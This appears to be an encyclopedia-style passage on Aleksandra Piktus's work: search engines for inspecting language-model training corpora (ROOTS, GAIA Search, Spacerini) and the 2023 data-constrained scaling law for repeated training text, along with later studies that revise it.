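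### The case for inspecting training data

From examples like these, Piktus and colleagues argued that looking through training data should be an essential step in developing a language model. Without it, they wrote, developers cannot tell which kinds of language a model will handle well, whether its data came from ethical sources, or how much of its output is memorized. They contrasted ROOTS with the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection whose texts experts picked by hand and got permission to use. Web corpora are thousands of times larger and contain whatever was easy to collect. Automatic filters help, but spammers adapt to them, and the team saw no way to keep improving the filters without looking at the data.

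In *Spacerini*, which Piktus co-wrote, Akiki, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023) made a similar complaint about researchers who train a model and ask questions about it only afterwards. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter harmful answers before users see them, but if anyone can download a model, as with BLOOM, nobody can impose such a filter on the downloaded copies. For this reason, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, regard careful study of the training data as the main defence for downloadable models.

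Search complements other ways of studying a corpus. Alexandra Sasha Luccioni, one of Piktus's co-authors, had earlier worked with Joseph Viviano to analyse about 1% of the files in a web archive. A sample like this can show how common hate speech is, but will probably miss a text that appears only a few times among billions. A search can find that text if someone thinks to look for it.

Piktus and her colleagues acknowledged that the tool had practical limits. Users could see only snippets, and only some of the datasets had links to the original pages. Exact search missed copies that differed in capitalization or punctuation, and keyword search could be slow.

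Openness also conflicted with privacy. The tool let people search for their own names, but it also made it easier for a malicious user to gather information about them from many sources. The program that hid personal details missed some of them. The team accepted this risk partly because people need to find their information before they can ask for its removal.

The larger problem was that no organisation was responsible for acting on such requests, because BigScience's governance structure had lasted only as long as the project. Piktus and colleagues planned to use the flagged results mainly for research, and suggested that a future project with the same data hosts could honour the requests. Even then, deleting a text from ROOTS would not remove what BLOOM had already learned from it.

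### GAIA Search and Spacerini

Piktus and Akiki then extended the approach to other corpora. *GAIA Search* (Piktus, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) describes a search engine for four collections. These include C4 and the Pile, mostly or entirely English corpora that developers have used for many models, and image captions from LAION, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

| Collection | Text | Snippets | Index |
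|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 829 GB | 1.59 billion | 1.3 TB |
| The Pile | 825 GB | 0.67 billion | 1.2 TB |
| ROOTS | 1.6 TB | 2.17 billion | 2.6 TB |
| LAION captions | 503 GB | 1.35 billion | 446 GB |

Like the ROOTS tool, GAIA used BM25 and hid personal details, but its snippets could be up to 256 words long. The team also published their code and step-by-step guides so that other researchers could build similar tools. While working on GAIA, they helped add a feature to Pyserini that builds an index as the text downloads, which is useful when a computer has room for the text or the index but not both. The team listed the cost of keeping such a search engine's index online as a limitation.

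Spacerini made the process easier for smaller collections. Akiki was its first author and Piktus the third of seven. The software loads a collection, builds an index, creates a search page from a template and publishes it on Hugging Face's website. The team demonstrated it with 13 search engines, including ones for French, Arabic and Swahili text. The free service allowed 50 gigabytes, far too little for ROOTS, although users could index its component datasets separately. An owner could also keep a collection private and let people search it without downloading it. Jernite's plan had similarly tried to make text useful for research without giving away copies.

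### A later search engine for FineWeb-2

In 2025, Altemir Marinas and colleagues built a similar tool in Switzerland for part of FineWeb-2, a web corpus that the SwissAI project was using to train a language model. They indexed about 1.5 terabytes of text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German, almost as much as ROOTS contains. Their system also ranks results with BM25, but it uses Elasticsearch, a widely used commercial search program, and offers more kinds of query. Users can allow for spelling mistakes, require several words to appear in the same document, or search for a phrase even if a word or two interrupts it.

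Most searches took a fraction of a second, but those that allowed for spelling mistakes averaged about 3.5 seconds on the German text. To test whether the system could detect memorized passages, the team searched for random stretches of text from the corpus. It found all the 100-word passages, taking about 0.06 seconds on average, but this was on the Swiss German text, which is only 113 megabytes.

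The team's searches for harmful content returned harmless pages too, so someone still has to review the matches. When the team searched another web corpus, FineWeb-edu, for "vaccines cause autism", the top results included pages that promoted the false claim, pages that refuted it and news reports about court cases. A developer who deleted every match would have removed the refutations along with the misinformation. A search for "transtrenders", an insult aimed at transgender people, also returned the website of an investment firm called Transtrend.

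## Training language models when text is scarce

Besides her tools for searching the contents of training data, Piktus's other main project at Hugging Face was about how much training data is available. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) examines what developers should do when a model could use more text than exists. Niklas Muennighoff led the project and trained and evaluated all the models. Piktus, the fifth of nine authors, created the datasets for testing two kinds of filter and helped with the writing, according to the paper's list of contributions.

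AIhub (2023) lists the paper as a runner-up for the main outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. The conference honoured four main-track papers out of 13,321 submissions, according to LUMI's *The NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards honor researchers*. LUMI is the supercomputer in Finland where the team trained its models.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

Developers measure a language model's error as its loss. At each point in a text, the model gives some probability *p* to the actual next token, and the loss is the average of −ln(*p*). A model that always gave that token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 10% would have a loss of 2.3. A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Developers fit it to many small training runs and use it to plan a large one.

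Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known scaling law in 2022. Other researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that the team trained:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that E is the loss no model can avoid, because the next word is rarely certain, while the second term is the loss added by too small a model and the third is the loss added by too little data. In the version that Muennighoff and colleagues used, E is 1.87 and both exponents are about 0.35, so doubling the data shrinks the third term by about 22%.

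Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, did better than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion, because it trained on four times as much text using a similar amount of computing.

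This advice greatly increased the demand for text. Under the Chinchilla law, a model with 530 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens, or more than 30 terabytes of text, almost 19 times the size of ROOTS. Muennighoff and colleagues cited a forecast that high-quality English text could run out by 2024, and noted that text was already scarce in most other languages. Repeating text was an obvious remedy, but the Chinchilla law assumes that every token is new. Most large models had trained for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against repeating data.

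### What repeated text is worth

The team trained more than 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens. Most of the text came from C4, the web corpus that Piktus also indexed for GAIA Search. In one set of experiments, they held the model's size and the total number of training tokens fixed and varied how much of the text was unique. They made each smaller dataset a subset of the larger ones so that differences in the choice of text would not distort the comparison.

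To describe the results, they assumed that each repetition of a corpus is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. Adding up these shrinking values and simplifying the sum gives a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repetitions, one less than the number of epochs. R* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. The team replaced D with D′ in the Chinchilla law, fitted the result to 182 of their runs and found that R* was about 15.4, so each repetition is worth about 6% less than the previous one.

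Training for four epochs on a corpus of 10 billion tokens repeats the data three times. Since e^(−3/15.4) is about 0.823, D′ is 10 + 10 × 15.4 × 0.177, or about 37 billion tokens. Four epochs are therefore worth about 3.7 times the corpus in fresh text. Sixteen epochs are worth about 10.6 times the corpus, and the limit is 16.4 times, however many epochs are run.

The next table shows models with 8.7 billion parameters that each trained on about 178 billion tokens in total. The scores are averages over 19 language tasks, and the third column comes from the formula.

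| Unique tokens | Epochs | Equivalent passes of fresh text | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 178 billion | 1 | 1.0 | 26.2 |
| 88 billion | 2 | 2.0 | 26.3 |
| 44 billion | 4 | 3.7 | 26.8 |
| 25 billion | 7 | 6.0 | 23.5 |
| 13 billion | 14 | 9.8 | 22.4 |
| 4 billion | 44 | 15.5 | 18.3 |

After four epochs, the loss was only 0.5% higher than with entirely new text. The slightly higher task score at four epochs is probably noise, since a model trained for three epochs scored only 24.3. In the 44-epoch run (last row), the loss began to rise partway through training. The formula cannot represent this rise, so the true value of those passes was lower than 15.5.

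Extra parameters also lose value when text is scarce, because a model that has already learned everything it can from a small corpus gains nothing from being larger. Muennighoff and colleagues described this with a matching formula, in which the constant was 5.3, compared with 15.4 for repetitions. They concluded that parameters lose their value sooner than repetitions, and that developers with more computing power should increase epochs slightly faster than model size. They tested this with 25 billion unique tokens. A model with 6.3 billion parameters, trained for 9.7 epochs, had a lower loss than an 8.7-billion-parameter model sized according to the Chinchilla law for the same computing budget. It also scored 25.9 on the language tasks, compared with 23.5 for the larger model.

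### Code and filtering

Besides repeating text, the team tried replacing part of it with Python code, using models with 4.2 billion parameters and 84 billion training tokens. With half the data replaced, the average score on language tasks was 23.8, compared with 22.1 for text alone. Most of the gain came from one set of puzzles about keeping track of people and objects in short stories, on which the text-only models scored zero. Without those puzzles, the averages were 23.8 with half code and 23.4 with text alone. At 90% code, the overall average fell to 19.3. The team suggested that developers could double their data with code and then repeat everything four times to get eight times as many useful tokens, although this estimate multiplies two separate results.

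Developers usually filter web text before training, which makes a shortage worse. The experiments with Piktus's datasets tested whether better text made up for having less of it. One filter used perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A small model trained on Wikipedia scored every document, and the team kept the quarter with the lowest perplexity. The other filter removed any document that shared a run of at least 100 characters with another. It found these overlaps with a suffix array, the data structure also used for exact search in the ROOTS tool. For OSCAR, the noisier of the two web corpora, a full suffix array needed too much memory, so the team built one from a quarter of the corpus and compared all the documents with that.

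The filtered datasets were smaller, so the team repeated them where necessary to reach the same 84 billion training tokens. These are the average scores of models with 4.2 billion parameters:

| Filter | C4 | OSCAR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 21.4 |
| Lowest-perplexity quarter | 25.3 | 23.3 |
| Overlapping documents removed | 20.5 | 22.8 |
| Filters from ROOTS | not tested | 22.0 |

Muennighoff and colleagues recommended filtering only noisy data. The deduplication results support this, since removing overlapping documents helped on OSCAR but not on C4. The perplexity filtering results fit less well, because the largest gain in the table was on C4, the cleaner corpus, but that gain almost disappeared with smaller models of 2.8 billion parameters. The tests did not measure other possible benefits of removing duplicates, such as reduced memorization.

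### Finnish and other small languages

Text is very scarce in many languages. The team ran one set of experiments with only 100 million unique tokens, roughly what remains of OSCAR's text in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering. Under the Chinchilla law, a model trained on that much text should have about 7 million parameters, but the best results came from models with 20 to 60 times as many, trained for 20 to 60 epochs. These models cut the loss by more than half but took about 7,000 times as much computing.

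Finnish is a less extreme case. Piktus and Muennighoff also co-wrote *FinGPT* (2023), in which Risto Luukkonen and colleagues built models for a language that less than 0.1% of the world's population speaks. They gathered Finnish web pages, news, social media posts and e-books, and trained seven models from scratch, the largest with 13 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model would need 260 billion tokens. By the formula for effective data, about 70 billion tokens of Finnish, repeated for four epochs, would be nearly equivalent. Luukkonen and colleagues also continued training BLOOM on a mixture of Finnish and its original data, so that the new model could build on what BLOOM had learned from other languages.

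### How the conclusions have held up

Researchers have since tested the 2023 conclusions in more detail, though mostly on models with 2 billion parameters or fewer. Their results may not carry over to the largest models.

The finding that repeating text for a few epochs works almost as well as using fresh text has held up best. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models on different amounts of fresh text and worked out how much fresh text would match each run on repeated text. For example, if a model that sees 1 billion tokens four times does as well as one that sees 3.1 billion fresh tokens once, the 3 billion repeated tokens have replaced 2.1 billion fresh ones, so each is worth 0.7 fresh tokens. In their main experiments, tokens in a second epoch were worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh ones.

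After that, the value fell much faster than the 2023 formula predicts. In models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were on average worth half as much as fresh ones after four or five epochs. By the formula for effective data, this would take about 25. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as data grows. Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss from repetition depends almost entirely on one quantity:

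z = R × N / U

Here z is the number of repetitions divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. Four epochs include three repetitions and, at a total of 20 tokens per parameter, leave five unique tokens per parameter, so z is 3 / 5, or 0.6. The extra loss is only about 0.01 bits per byte, a measure of loss that does not depend on how a program splits text into tokens.

A single value of R* for all models now looks wrong. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, let R* vary with the size of the model and the amount of unique text, and found that a constant value gave prediction errors about 40% larger. When Chai and Xiong trained models on the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. The best number stayed near four when the amount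 of unique web text grew in step with the model. A developer who moves to a larger model without finding more text should therefore repeat that text less.

Researchers disagree about whether having more text per parameter makes repetition more useful. Qin and colleagues found that it makes each repeated token less valuable. Extrapolating from models of at most 600 million parameters, they recommended four epochs only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about as much text as the Chinchilla law advises, and fewer for larger models. Chai and Xiong found the opposite, and suggested that estimating a token's value from a fitted formula, as Qin and colleagues did, magnifies small errors. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) supports Chai and Xiong's finding with mathematical analysis and experiments on language models.

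The 2023 law also left out overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training text so closely that it gets worse at predicting new text. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen this happen, but they expected better training settings to prevent it and removed most of the affected runs before fitting their formula. Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for it instead:

L = E + A / N^α + B / (U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N / U

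The third term counts repeated tokens as fully useful. The last term raises the loss with each repetition, and raises it faster when a large model has little text. The constant P measures how prone a training method is to overfitting. On the team's own repeated runs, this version explained 95% of the variation in loss and the 2023 formula explained 58%. It also fitted the 2023 team's published data better.

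The expectation about training settings was partly right. Lovelace and colleagues increased weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, to ten times its usual strength, and P fell by about 70%. But stronger weight decay made models worse when they saw each text only once, so it helps mainly when developers repeat their data heavily.

The advice to increase epochs faster than model size has fared worst. Lovelace and colleagues traced it to the constants in the underlying Chinchilla law, which the 2023 team had estimated from Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs instead of their own. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in the 2023 team's single-epoch runs, where repetition played no part. New constants, fitted to those runs, explained 99% and reversed the advice, favouring larger models and fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues then trained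 the models that each law recommended:

| Unique tokens | Operations | 2023 law | Perplexity | Law with overfitting penalty | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 500 million parameters, 7 epochs | 23.91 | 700 million parameters, 5 epochs | 22.90 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 550 million parameters, 6 epochs | 18.65 | 700 million parameters, 5 epochs | 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | 950 million parameters, 7 epochs | 19.34 | 2.2 billion parameters, 3 epochs | 17.73 |

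In the last two rows, following the 2023 law with twice the computing power produced a worse model. These tests used far less text than the 2023 team's own comparison, which used 25 billion unique tokens and favored the smaller model. The new analysis changes the general rule but does not overturn that result. Chai and Xiong's answer falls between the two. They found that model size and epochs should grow together until about five or six epochs, after which extra computing power stopped helping within the range they studied. They also found that a slightly different balance made almost no difference to the loss.

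The effect of repeating data depends on the kind of text more than the 2023 experiments could show. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeated mathematical text can largely replace fresh mathematical text, but that heavy repetition of Wikipedia works poorly. Chai and Xiong found that code loses its value sooner than prose when repeated. In one experiment, 12 epochs gave a lower loss than one for ordinary web text but a higher loss for code. This is a reason to be cautious about adding code and then repeating the whole mixture, although the 2023 team measured how much code helped with language tasks, not how well models predicted more code.

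Muennighoff and colleagues always repeated a whole dataset, and warned that their formula might not apply to repeating only part of one. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, tested that case by filling 10% of the training data with copies of a small set of documents. An intermediate number of copies did the most damage. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst number was around 100 to 155 copies of each document, which left the model no better than one trained on unique text with two-thirds of the compute. A corpus can contain such copies by accident, so removing duplicates may be worthwhile even when a developer plans to repeat the whole corpus. Chai and Xiong found that repetition was far more harmful when a model saw the same portion of text several times in a row than when it saw that portion once per epoch.

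The 2023 study did not cover fine-tuning, where repetition can have a different effect. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares training for many epochs on a small set of long, worked-out reasoning examples with training for a single epoch on a larger set. For the same amount of training, repeating the small set could give better results.
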